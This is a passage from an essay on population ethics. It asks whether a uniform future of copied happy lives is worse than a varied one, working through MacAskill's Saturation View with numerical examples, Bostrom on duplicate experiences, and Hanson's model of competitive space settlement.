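MacAskill still prefers Variety after accounting for its usefulness and for uncertainty about what is good. His opponents can reply that this is to be expected, because every uniform place people have lived in had ordinary human drawbacks, and the habit of disliking such places would persist even in a thought experiment that removes those drawbacks.

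But the same reply would undermine many other moral judgements. People also learned to value happiness, honesty and fairness in a world where all three were useful, yet few conclude that happiness is good only as a means. Knowing that a preference may have arisen because it was useful is a reason to trust it less, but it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken, and we have little other evidence on this question.

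### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. In a comment that *The Reified Referent* quotes, he argued that the variety in Variety benefits nobody. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety would make some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better, and that would be hard to justify to that person. Thornley also cited Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

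MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not claiming that anyone is better off in Variety. He adds that if an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, then art, knowledge and the natural environment can't have value of their own either. This will worry people who already value such things for their own sake, but someone who accepts the total view can agree that these things have no value of their own.

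He also compares Thornley's complaint with one that might arise within a single life. Suppose you choose a hundred different pleasures over the best pleasure a hundred times. On ninety-nine of those occasions you could have been having the best one, but you would hardly have grounds for complaint, because what matters is how your life goes as a whole. The two cases differ, though, because your self on any one day shares in the rest of your life, whereas a cellist at 8 gets nothing from the existence of a beekeeper she will never meet.

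Thornley's question has a definite answer only if the same people exist in both worlds, and usually they wouldn't. An agent deciding which minds to create might choose between a cellist, a beekeeper and a mathematician (Variety) and three mathematicians (Homogeneity). If it chooses Variety, the cellist can't complain that she would have been happier in Homogeneity, because she wouldn't have existed. The two extra mathematicians can't complain either, because they don't exist. So nobody is worse off in Variety or better off in Homogeneity.

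Chappell uses a similar point against those who say ethics is only about what we owe to individuals. They can't explain why it would be good to create more happy people, because people who never exist can't lose anything. Someone who accepts the total view thinks it would be good to create them, and so already thinks that one world can be better than another without being better for anyone. Chappell concludes that this "opens the door" to caring about how lives relate to each other. It does allow for that concern, but it gives no reason to have it, since one can regret that a world contains less happiness than it might have without also regretting that its happiness is all of one kind.

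*The Reified Referent*, which uses the example of two sealed rooms to argue that variety is an illusion of the spectator, acknowledges a similar puzzle. Nobody feels the sum of everyone's happiness. Nobody in a sealed room feels inequality either, so it is hard to say why two people with happiness levels of 6 would be better than one at 2 and one at 10. The paper answers that adding up happiness counts only things that somebody feels, whereas a person who values variety counts a joy for less because of a relation that nobody feels. This difference is real, but the two sides disagree largely about whether it matters.

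One commenter on the post volunteered to be the cellist. If everyone else had the same perfect life, they might choose a slightly worse one just so that the universe contained something different, even if nobody benefited. A few such volunteers could answer Thornley's question only for themselves, not for the trillions of others that Variety needs.

### Does an exact copy add any experience?

Everything so far assumes that a trillion copies have a trillion experiences. Bostrom (2006) examines the alternative in *Quantity of experience*. If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, then on the view he calls Duplication there are two experiences that feel the same, while on the view he calls Unification there is only one experience, produced by both brains. How many experiences there are is a separate question from how many persons there are.

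If Unification were true, a trillion exact copies of the mathematician would contain no more happiness than one, so the benevolent agent's plan would not maximise happiness. The total view would favour Variety by an enormous margin. The agent could get round this by making tiny changes to each copy. MacAskill observes that, on this view, a copy would count in full if some object in the background were a slightly different shade. The best future would then be a huge number of almost identical lives, which would not satisfy people who want variety.

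Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if an identical brain state already existed somewhere else. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. If so, Unification implies that nothing we do could create pain or pleasure, and Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with that consequence.

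He also argues that if identical experiences merged into one, it would be hard to explain how anyone learns from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will get 3.1 through some mistake or fluke. We can still trust our reading, because if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences merged, each precise experience of reading a thermometer would occur exactly once, whatever the true temperature was, and correct readings would no longer outnumber flukes.

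The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time between them until all the matter in each brain has moved to the other side. If you were the brain on the left, there was no point at which you crossed the table, yet you have ended up on the right. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along, and ultimately that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom answers that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we call yours.

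Duplication raises a question about how to count minds. Bostrom imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart to make two computers. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs. He also argues that with unreliable or partly separated components, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. An agent that accepted the total view would have to care about this, since it might be able to double the number of happy minds by insulating the wires in its computers.

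### How much another copy is worth

Even if every copy has its own experience, later copies might add less value to the world than earlier ones. Schwitzgebel imagines a universe that begins, runs its course, collapses and then repeats exactly, and asks whether it is better for this to happen twice than once. He sets out four possible answers: the second run might add nothing, add as much value as the first, add some value but less than the first, or make things worse.

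To choose between them, Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds, as people wrongly believe real goldfish do. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, delighted each time by the same reeds, stones and stranger coming the other way. If you told it that it had done all this before, it would still want to see what was round the next bend. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to want this, however many laps it had swum. He concludes that repetition always adds something, though he allows the first lap may be special.

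The goldfish example is a good argument for valuing copies. A copied mathematician who proves a theorem is as thrilled as the original was, and her thrill would be just as real if she knew about the others. But the goldfish already exists, so stopping it would deprive it of something it wants, whereas not creating another copy deprives nobody. The example is therefore better evidence against ending a repetitive life than for starting another one.

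It also leaves open how much each repetition adds, and step 4 of the argument depends on that. Suppose one life is worth 1, and a trillion different lives of the same quality are worth a trillion. The figures below are only illustrations of what a trillion copies might be worth.

| What each further copy adds | Value of a trillion copies |
|---|---|
| As much as the first | 1 trillion |
| A tenth as much as the first | About 100 billion |
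| A half for the second, a third for the third, and so on | About 28 |
| Half as much as the copy before it | About 2 |
| Nothing | 1 |

The goldfish case rules out only the last row. If every further copy adds a tenth as much as the first, the uniform universe loses 90 per cent of its potential value but is still worth a hundred billion excellent lives. If each copy adds half as much as the one before, copies after the first handful add almost nothing. Both are forms of diminishing returns, and both fit the intuition that Variety is better than Homogeneity. Choosing between them takes a more exact theory, such as the one MacAskill builds on this intuition.

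The loss also depends on what the agent copies. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter described a life that included friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort, all at a very high level. A universe of such lives would leave out the ascetic who spends decades on one kind of painting, along with many other specialists. The commenter doubted that this mattered much. The copied life already covers most of the broad kinds of life. If we divide lives finely enough for every specialist to count as a separate kind, we may end up valuing permutations for their own sake, and a thousand painters who differ only in their favourite shade of blue would be worth more than a thousand copies of someone who had done nearly everything.

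## The Saturation View: a theory that counts variety as part of value

If later copies of a life add less value than the first, we need to know how quickly the value falls and how alike two lives must be before one counts as a copy of the other. MacAskill's Saturation View deals with both in a single formula. Forethought published it as a draft on 24 April 2026, with a warning that it probably contains errors. MacAskill wrote in Forethought's replies to comments a couple of weeks later that he and Tarsney were working on a more polished academic paper, but the April draft is still the fullest account.

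### A map of experiences

The theory uses an imaginary map on which each point is a type of experience and similar types are close together. An experience's type depends on what kind of feeling it is (such as joy or awe), what it is about, how complex it is, and whether it builds or fades. It doesn't depend on how good the experience is for the person having it, so two people can have the same type of experience even if one of them enjoys it more.

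MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel in a dark room, with a tiny lamp over every point. A good experience sends current to the lamp over its type and to the lamps nearby, and a better experience sends more current. Each lamp has a maximum brightness and gets harder to brighten as it approaches that limit, so the trillionth experience of a type makes almost no visible difference, while the first few do. The value of a world is the brightness of the whole wheel, minus the brightness of a separate wheel for bad experiences.

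In symbols:

V(w) = ∫ C·L⁺ dμ − ∫ C·L⁻ dμ

Here w is a world, treated as a list of all the experiences in it, each with a type and a level of wellbeing, and V(w) is the world's value. The integral ∫ adds up over the whole map, and μ measures the size of each region, so larger regions count for more. C is how much value a point can contribute when fully lit, and its total over the map is finite. L⁺ is the illumination that good experiences produce at a point, from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully lit), and L⁻ is the same for bad experiences.

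Illumination depends on intensity, the amount of wellbeing concentrated around a point s:

I⁺(s) = Σ u·κ(d(t, s)/R(u))

L⁺(s) = φ(I⁺(s))

The sum Σ runs over every good experience in the world. For each one, u is its wellbeing, t is its type and d(t, s) is the distance from t to s. R(u) is its reach, the distance at which it stops contributing, which may be greater for better experiences. The fraction κ falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the limit of its reach. The saturation function φ converts intensity into illumination. It always rises but never exceeds 1, and it is concave, meaning that it flattens out as intensity grows. I⁻ and L⁻ work the same way for bad experiences, using the size of the harm.

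Because φ is concave, a given amount of happiness adds the most value where the map is dark. MacAskill also requires that copies of a single type, however many there are, leave a substantial part of the map unlit, and that barely good experiences, even all together, be unable to produce as much value as better ones can.

### Nine cells

Forethought's draft illustrates the theory with a map of only nine cells, arranged in a square. The centre cell is for experiences with wellbeing between −0.01 and 0.01, which affect only that cell. Every other experience divides its wellbeing equally between its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. An experience in a corner therefore affects four cells, and one in the middle of an edge affects six. Each cell can contribute up to 1, and the saturation function is

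φ(x) = x/(x + 1)

so an intensity of 1 lights a cell halfway and an intensity of 3 lights it three quarters of the way.

The draft's example has two red experiences with wellbeing 3 and 5, a purple one at 6, and a turquoise one at −4. Red and turquoise are corners, and purple is the edge cell next to red.

1. The red experiences total 8, which gives 2 to each of four cells.
2. The purple experience gives 1 to each of six cells. Four of these are the cells that red has already lit, so they now have 3 each, and the other two have 1.
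3. Four cells at 0.75 and two at 0.5 give a positive illumination of 4.
4. The turquoise experience gives a negative intensity of 1 to each of four cells, for a negative illumination of 2.
5. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

On the total view, the same world would be worth 10.

Variety matters more as a world gets larger. The next table applies the draft's rules to new examples. It compares a world where all wellbeing comes from one edge type with a world that divides the same total equally among the eight outer types.

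| Total wellbeing | One edge type | Eight outer types | Advantage of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
| 72 | 5.54 | 7.90 | 43% |
| 7,200 | 5.995 | 8.987 | 50% |

In the uniform world with a total of 72, six cells have an intensity of 12, so each has an illumination of 12/13. In the varied world, every cell is lit, with an intensity of 15 at the centre, 9 in each edge cell and 5.25 in each corner.

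At a total of 0.72, hardly any cell has begun to saturate, so it makes little difference which types the world contains. At 7,200, the uniform world has nearly saturated its six cells. Its value can never reach 6, however large that world grows, whereas the varied world's value can approach 9. A civilisation confined to one planet would therefore lose little value by being uniform, but it would lose much more if it stayed uniform as it filled galaxies.

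A nine-cell map is too coarse to represent variety well, though. The score rises with how much of the map the types reach, and two types on opposite edges reach all nine cells between them. If they share a total of 72 equally, the world scores 7.91, slightly more than it would with all eight types.

### How large is large?

MacAskill thinks a proper map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting only a tiny area. This assumption, which he calls tiny reach, makes a monoculture lose far more of the possible value. If no type can light more than one part in 10<sup>24</sup> of the map, endless copies of one type can never reach more than that fraction of the possible value, however happy they are.

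He also suggests soft saturation, which means that value adds up in the ordinary way until there are a great many similar experiences. The function in the nine-cell model isn't soft, since a cell that is half lit has already lost half of what straightforward addition would give it. One alternative is

φ(x) = x/(1 + x<sup>k</sup>)<sup>1/k</sup>

With k = 10, a half-lit cell has lost only about one part in 10,000. The number of copies needed to light a cell halfway could also be enormous. MacAskill's example is about 10<sup>36</sup>, or a trillion trillion trillion. Under either assumption, the total view would be almost exactly right about any world we are used to. He compares the total view to Newton's physics, which works well until conditions become extreme.

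Whether the loss in step 4 is enormous or negligible depends on how many lives a settled universe would hold and how many copies of a life it takes to approach the limit. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, quote Bostrom's estimates that settling the stars could support at least 10<sup>32</sup> human lives of a century each, or 10<sup>52</sup> similar lives in computer simulations. Suppose that 10<sup>36</sup> copies of a life take its region halfway to the limit, and that φ has the same shape as in the nine-cell model. Then 10<sup>32</sup> copies of one life would be worth very nearly as much as 10<sup>32</sup> different lives, and step 4 would be false. But 10<sup>52</sup> copies would be worth less than 10<sup>36</sup> different lives, so a monoculture of simulated people would lose almost all the value it could have had. MacAskill offers 10<sup>36</sup>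 only as an example, and nobody has proposed a way to find the real figure.

If the loss is enormous, many futures that seem varied to us would suffer it too. In Forethought's replies, MacAskill points out that a future could contain a great variety of joyful, human-inspired lives and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, because it left out alien and artificial forms of life. The contented collective would then differ from a more familiar human utopia mainly in covering a smaller part of the range of possible lives.

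### What else the theory is meant to solve

MacAskill offers the theory as a solution to three older problems as well, and he counts this among the arguments for valuing variety.

The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and illustrated it with lives of potatoes and Muzak. MacAskill thinks it is no coincidence that the example was so monotonous. In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences light only the centre cell, so the value of a world of them can never reach 1, while the value of a world of excellent experiences can approach 9.

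**Fanaticism.** If value has no upper limit, an agent that maximises expected value should give up a certain utopia for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. An upper limit prevents this. Suppose a civilisation in the nine-cell model can choose between a certain world worth 8 and a gamble that yields either a better world or nothing. Every world is worth less than 9, so the gamble can be worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 8/9.

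MacAskill also considers a chain of gambles, each of which multiplies total wellbeing by ten with a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything. Every step sounds like a good bet, but after 50,000 steps the chance that anything is left is roughly 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. On his view, one should stop when the only way to multiply wellbeing by ten is to add near-duplicates of what already exists.

On the total view, a world with infinitely many people at wellbeing 2 is no better than one with infinitely many at wellbeing 1, because both totals are infinite. The Saturation View gives every world a finite score. Unlike the total view, it also implies that adding a few people of a different kind would improve a world with infinitely many copies of one happy life.

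### Who draws the map?

These solutions depend on an assumption about the map's shape. If barely good experiences could light all of it, the Repugnant Conclusion would return. MacAskill requires that they can't, which critics call a patch. For all anyone knows, lives that are barely worth living might come in more varieties than excellent ones.

He has two answers. The first is that the map represents "variety worth having", and our considered judgements, including our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion, determine its shape. It isn't meant to describe something that exists independently of ethics. The second is that the requirement is plausible anyway, because "barely good" covers a tiny part of the range of wellbeing and some experiences don't come in barely good versions. For example, it is hard to imagine an almost neutral moment of creative insight, though a bike ride can be almost neutral.

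A map drawn to match our judgements can't count as evidence for them, although it is legitimate to adjust a theory to fit those judgements, since moral philosophers have few other tests. Someone who is happy with a universe of copies could draw a map with a single point on it, and the theory would give them no reason to change it. The formula is more useful for people who already value variety, because it requires them to say how much similarity matters and accept the consequences.

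A reader of Forethought's newsletter found a gap in the requirement. Lives whose great joys and terrible lows almost cancel out are barely worth living overall, but they could be as varied as anyone wanted. MacAskill would rather apply the theory to individual experiences than to whole lives. The joys in these lives would then count as much as anyone else's, so enough of these lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. He accepts this because he doesn't find this version of the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

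The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more basic objection, comparing the map to a central planner's plans for a society. On this account, people work out what is worth caring about by living, and nobody can write that knowledge down and compute with it. Variety creates value because it leads to discoveries. One can reply that a theory can rank outcomes without requiring anyone to plan them, and that a civilisation could light more of the map by leaving people alone. But an optimising agent would have to act on some map, and that map would leave out whatever the agent's designers hadn't thought of.

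### The price of variety

Many people who object that variety benefits nobody have in mind little or no loss of wellbeing. The nine-cell model allows much larger losses. If each life is treated as a single experience, a world of eight people who all live the same edge type of life at wellbeing 9 is worth 5.54. If they instead lived eight different types of life at wellbeing 2.5, their world would be worth 6.04, although each of them would have lost nearly three quarters of their wellbeing. Adding more people with the same type of life at wellbeing 9 to the uniform world wouldn't make it match the varied one, because its value can never reach 6.

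Soft saturation removes this result for eight people, but not for populations large enough to saturate their part of the map, which are the ones that matter for step 4.

MacAskill can appeal to his idea that, morally, we may all be living one life. The eight people's sacrifice would then be one long life becoming less intense and more varied. Utilitarians who play down the boundaries between people have often concluded that each moment of experience should be valued separately and the values added up. MacAskill concludes instead that earlier experiences can affect how much value a later one adds, whoever has them.

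His restricted version of the Pareto principle applies when the same people exist and have the same types of experience. In that case, making somebody worse off can improve the world only if somebody else gains, although the gain may be smaller than the loss.

### Suffering that hardly counts

A limit on how good a world can be raises the question of whether there is also a limit on how bad it can be. By default, MacAskill treats good and bad alike. This leads to what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem, which he thinks is the strongest argument against his view.

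Suppose the nine-cell world already contains suffering of one corner type that totals −400. Adding another experience of that type at −4 lowers the world's value by only about 0.0004. In a world with no other suffering, the same experience would have lowered it by 2, though the victim suffers just as much in both cases. A pleasure of just 0.01 in an unlit part of the map would add about 25 times as much value as the extra suffering removes, so the theory implies that creating both together would make the world better.

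If the theory dropped its limit for suffering and let suffering add up without end, worlds could be far worse than any world could be good, and the worst possibilities would dominate every decision. MacAskill describes a choice between a certain billion galaxies of suffering and a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minute chance of creating a vast number of slightly bad lives. If that number is large enough, this version of the theory implies that one should choose the suffering.

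A compromise is to cap the badness of suffering at a much larger amount than the goodness of happiness. Some amounts of suffering would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could outweigh them, and MacAskill isn't sure whether that counts against the idea. Near the cap, more suffering would still make things only slightly worse.

He argues that other theories share the problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering already. You can do nothing, or do something that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. On any theory with a limit on badness, the existing suffering could be so great that you should take the second option if you maximise expected value. So we have to accept fanaticism, accept that extra suffering can matter very little, or make decisions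 under uncertainty in a different way.

This is a reason not to single out the Saturation View, but it doesn't make it easier to accept that repeated suffering counts for less. Soft saturation reduces the problem in practice. If it takes 10<sup>36</sup> near-copies to get halfway to the limit, the suffering of billions of hens in factory farms counts almost in full, even if their experiences are nearly identical. But an expanding civilisation could reach such numbers, and it could then treat another galaxy of similar suffering as negligible.

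### Priority for unusual people

If the Saturation View measured variety across whole lives, it would imply that helping people with unusual lives is better. In the nine-cell world, one edge type has a total wellbeing of 72. If a single person of the opposite edge type had only just come into existence, a small gain for them would add about 85 times as much value as the same gain for someone of the first type. MacAskill describes the problem as favouring "weirdos" over "normies", even when the normies are worse off and would gain more.

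This is his main reason for applying the theory to experiences. An eccentric inventor and an office worker lead very different lives, but both get thirsty, laugh at jokes and worry about their children, so relieving one person's headache is worth about as much as relieving the other's. The reply works less well for people whose experiences are unlike anyone else's. The first person to perceive a new colour would still have priority, though only for that experience.

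A commenter named Vitalik raised a similar worry that, if everyone in a society has a moderately good life, it might be best to give any extra resources to one person, since the world would otherwise lack a wealthy tycoon. Forethought concedes in its replies that this can happen, but only if the money changes what the person's experiences are like, because being better off doesn't count as a separate type. When variety stays the same, inequality never improves things, and it makes them worse if the function that converts wellbeing to intensity gives extra weight to people who have less.

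### Egyptians and aliens

The Saturation View violates separability, the principle that people who exist, unchanged, in both of two options make no difference to which option is better. The total view satisfies it. On the Saturation View, whether it would be better to create a musician or a mathematician could depend on how many musicians lived in ancient Egypt, or on what is happening in a galaxy we will never see. This seems strange, and we could never find out most of the relevant facts.

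MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has already given up separability. A world is varied when its inhabitants differ from one another, so the value each one adds must depend on the others. He also thinks the Egyptian example is much less convincing if we imagine that trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed. It would then seem reasonable to take them into account before making another.

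He also argues that the failure is limited. If two populations light separate parts of the map, their combined value is the sum of their separate values, and neither affects any decision about the other. No two populations meet this condition in the nine-cell model, because every type reaches the centre cell. On a much larger map, where each type reaches only a tiny part, most small populations would meet it. Ancient Egyptians would then be irrelevant to our decisions unless we were considering creating people with very similar experiences, and most aliens would be irrelevant too.

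More speculatively, he suggests that the types within reach of my life might be the lives that would continue mine. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, rather than being the same person. If a perfect psychological copy of me appeared by chance in another galaxy, perhaps it would continue my life. Most people already accept that the value of one part of a life can depend on the rest.

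The limits on the failure help with everyday decisions, but they are less helpful to a civilisation deciding what to do with billions of galaxies, because populations of that size are the most likely to overlap.

### A universe that is already full

Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show that when the background population (the people and animals who will exist whatever we choose) is very large, many theories that reject separability rank our options as a separable theory would.

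Average utilitarianism, on which a world is better if its average wellbeing is higher, is the simplest example. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or create 10<sup>17</sup> new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising the ten billion gives the higher average. Now add a background population of 10<sup>20</sup> animals with an average wellbeing of 0. Creating the new people now increases the overall average much more than raising the ten billion does, so the ranking reverses.

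The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Adding a population X to a background Z changes the average by

|X| × (average of X − average of Z)/(|X| + |Z|)

where |X| and |Z| are the numbers of individuals. When Z is vastly larger than X, the bottom of the fraction is almost the same whatever we do. All that matters is how many individuals we add and how far their average is above the background's, and those contributions simply add up.

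The background may well be large. In the 2020 version, Tarsney and Thomas estimate, on assumptions they call conservative, that about 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates in the last 500 million years. If animals with simpler brains and shorter lives count for less, the mammals are equivalent to about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> humans, still thousands of times the present human population. One could instead ignore everyone our actions can't affect, but then two agents who accepted the same theory could work against each other, because people in one agent's future would be in the other's past.

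Their results don't apply directly to the Saturation View, because they cover only theories that depend solely on how many individuals there are at each level of wellbeing. But something similar happens if we add only a little to regions that are already bright, because φ is then almost a straight line over the range we can affect. Each type has a nearly fixed value per unit of wellbeing, which is higher where the background is dimmer, and the value of what we add is the sum of these contributions. Variety among the lives we create therefore stops mattering, and only their difference from the background counts.

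For example, in the nine-cell model, start with a background of 7,200 spread equally over the eight outer types, and add 72 more. The world's value rises by about 0.000126 if we spread the addition over all eight types, and by about 0.000134 if we put it all into one edge type. Putting it all into one edge type is slightly better because an edge type sends a larger share of its wellbeing to the corners, which are the dimmest cells. Without the background, the varied population was better by 43 per cent.

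Past life on Earth is probably too small a background to deprive variety of its weight. Even 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates are few compared with the 10<sup>32</sup> or more people who might live if we settled the stars, and it is unlikely that any of those vertebrates experienced proving a theorem. Aliens could be far more numerous, and Tarsney and Thomas think the background is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the whole population our own future could contain. On MacAskill's view, the effect of aliens depends on how varied they are. If they had all become monocultures, almost all possible kinds of experience would still be missing, and it would be as important as ever for us to differ from one another. If they had already had most kinds of experience, our own uniformity would make the universe only slightly worse.

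A reader of Forethought's replies pointed out that in an infinite universe with enough variety, every possible type of experience already occurs infinitely often. The map would then be fully lit, and nothing we did could make the world better or worse. MacAskill anticipates this in his draft and admits that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. A fully lit region would have an infinitely small amount of room left, so one more happy life would still be a tiny improvement.

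This would allow the theory to imply that ending a famine is better than causing one. But then filling every galaxy within our reach with copies of one person, rather than with the most varied people imaginable, would change the value of the universe by at most an infinitely small amount.

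## Expansion by many settlers instead of one agent

In every case so far, one mind or policy decides what the universe will contain, as steps 1 and 2 of the argument assume. Settlers might instead leave at different times and for different reasons, with no government over them. Many people would expect such settlers to become more varied than anyone could have planned.

### Experiments of living

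In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford starts from the political philosopher Francis Fukuyama's prediction that the world's societies will keep becoming more alike. Fukuyama thought the result would be peaceful but sad, with no new art or philosophy and little to do except look after the museum of human history. Crawford wants to keep the peace while avoiding this stagnation, and he thinks that will eventually take starships.

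Crawford bases part of his case on John Locke's view that people build all their ideas out of what they perceive and how they reflect on it. If so, nobody can imagine anything wholly new, and a civilisation that wants new ideas has to find new things. It would run out of them on one planet and, much later, in one solar system. Crawford also thinks that settling other stars would let cultures diversify. He borrows John Stuart Mill's phrase "different experiments of living", and quotes the novelist Olaf Stapledon's hope for a "commonwealth of worlds", each with its own kind of humanity, that would pool what they learned.

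This shows that settlers would have the opportunity to differ, but whether they did would depend partly on how they lived. People with bodies would have to adapt to high gravity or a dim red sun, and after a few thousand years their art would presumably reflect those conditions. Digital minds could avoid adapting by living in the same simulated environment around every star.

Settlements could also differ from one another while each allowed no differences among its own people. Crawford asks whether colonies that began as liberal democracies might become dictatorships, and whether outsiders should try to prevent this or respect their independence. A thousand planets with a thousand state religions would vary a lot, but Mill would have objected to all of them because nobody on any of them would be free to try another way of living.

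How much settlements differ also depends on how alike people are when they leave Earth. Crawford (2019), in *Widening Perspectives*, favours both an ambitious space programme and the eventual political unification of Earth. Unification need not make settlers alike, because people can share a government without sharing a culture. But if Earth's cultures had merged before the first ships left, every settlement would start from the same culture, and any differences would have to develop afterwards.

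### Out of contact

Stapledon's commonwealth needs its members to talk to each other. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster. The ancestors of mammals separated from those of birds and crocodiles roughly that long ago. The message's senders might have changed as much as those animals have by the time it arrived.

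The expansion of space would eventually cut the settled clusters of galaxies off from one another, ending all communication between them. After that, none could conquer, correct or imitate another. Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that a civilisation afraid of invasion might welcome the widening gap.

Distance also limits how large a single mind can be, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed in a December 2025 talk (posted in January 2026). A mind built around a star would be several light-minutes across, so it might have one thought every few minutes. It couldn't share its thinking with a part of itself at Alpha Centauri, because each exchange would take years. To settle there, it would have to send a successor and trust it. If it expected the successor's values to diverge from its own, it would have less reason to expand than step 1 suggests, and might not send one.

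Isolation allows settlements to diverge, but they may still stay alike, as two copies of a recording would if someone carried them to different galaxies. Isolation also prevents good ideas from spreading, so each cluster of galaxies might have less variety even if the universe had more. This hardly matters under theories like the Saturation View, which count variety whether or not anyone can observe it. But someone who values variety because people learn from one another would find a scattered civilisation much less attractive than Stapledon's commonwealth.

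### The fastest settlers

Settlers who live far apart are free to differ, but competition could take that freedom away. The economist Robin Hanson explains how in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998).

Hanson's settlers travel in "seeds", ships that can each found a colony. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star with planets, and the colony grows there until it launches seeds of its own. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found, if every oasis ahead is free, is

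G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources it has accumulated, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Dust and breakdowns destroy the others.

Suppose that G is above 1 at the front of the wave, so that each colony founds more than one new colony on average. Then a colony could leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still expect to found at least one. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until colonies can't leave any earlier without dying out, which happens when G equals 1. At the front, therefore, only one of a colony's seeds survives on average.

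An invented example shows what helps settlers win the race. Sending a seed uses one unit of resources, and the colony it founds starts with one unit. A colony's resources grow tenfold every century. The next oasis is always 100 light-years away, a seed takes 200 years to get there, and one seed in a thousand survives.

| Settlers | Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive | Speed of advance |
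|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 500 | 100,000 | 100 | 14% of light speed |
| Spend half their resources on art | 330 | 1,000 | 1 | 19% of light speed |
| Spend everything on seeds | 300 | 1,000 | 1 | 20% of light speed |

The artists give up half of what they produce and advance only about 6 per cent more slowly. But after 10,000 light-years they are about 3,000 years behind, and others already own the oases they wanted. The patient settlers have a hundred times as many surviving seeds, but no unclaimed oases ahead to send them to.

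Hanson's result requires that nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list message from the same year, he explains why enforcement would be difficult. The settlers are already moving at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the effort needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. His essay *The Great Filter* makes the general point that other colonists will outnumber those who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to reproduce.

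The race also affects what the settlers build. If the danger per light-year is constant, making a seed twice as hard to destroy reduces A to its square root. A colony that would otherwise need a trillion ordinary seeds would need only a million of the tougher kind, or a thousand that were twice as tough again. It should therefore be willing to spend a million times as many resources on each of the tougher seeds, and much of its ingenuity would go into armour.

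Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers turn whatever supports fast growth into seeds, nearly all of which perish, and they ignore resources that yield slowly, such as most starlight. Behind the front, later generations stay longer at each oasis. But if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they use the time to prepare to catch up with the front instead of building a lasting civilisation. Most of the settled universe would lie far behind the front and contain few people and much unused matter. Hanson thought this might explain why our surroundings look empty even if aliens had once passed through.

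The leading settlers have all come to value much the same thing, which is whatever keeps them in front. Nobody chose or enforces this outcome. Unlike the contented collective, these settlers have no particular reason to be happy.

### How strong is the selection?

Slower settlers with other values could follow Hanson's first wave and live on what it ignored. They would bring back some variety, at least near where the expansion began. If they came from the same place at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half its volume, since 0.79<sup>3</sup> is 0.49. Hanson's model mostly leaves these settlers out, which he calls perhaps its most serious omission.

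Selection in Hanson's model also requires many generations. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that selection has time to work in the model because the hops are short. *Relativistic Colonization* explains that a civilisation could instead send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, since a single solar system has enough material for all of them. Each probe would then copy itself and settle the galaxy where it lands. Travelling 4 billion light-years would take a thousand hops between galaxies at 4 million light-years each, but a direct probe makes the trip in one, so there are no intermediate colonies to select among.

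Settlers who want more than speed could also imitate the racers at first, putting all their resources into seeds until no reachable oasis was left, and only then begin on the art. The instructions to do this would add almost nothing to a seed's weight. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be ten light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, which is probably less than the difference luck would make. The lag would keep growing in an endless universe, but the reachable universe is finite, which limits how large the lag can get.

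Waiting might even be an advantage, because computers can do more with the same energy when their surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and his co-authors estimate that energy saved for the very distant future could do up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computing as it could now. A civilisation of digital minds might therefore want to settle first and live later anyway. But its members would have to put expansion first for billions of years without coming to value it for its own sake, and would then have to defend the energy they had saved.

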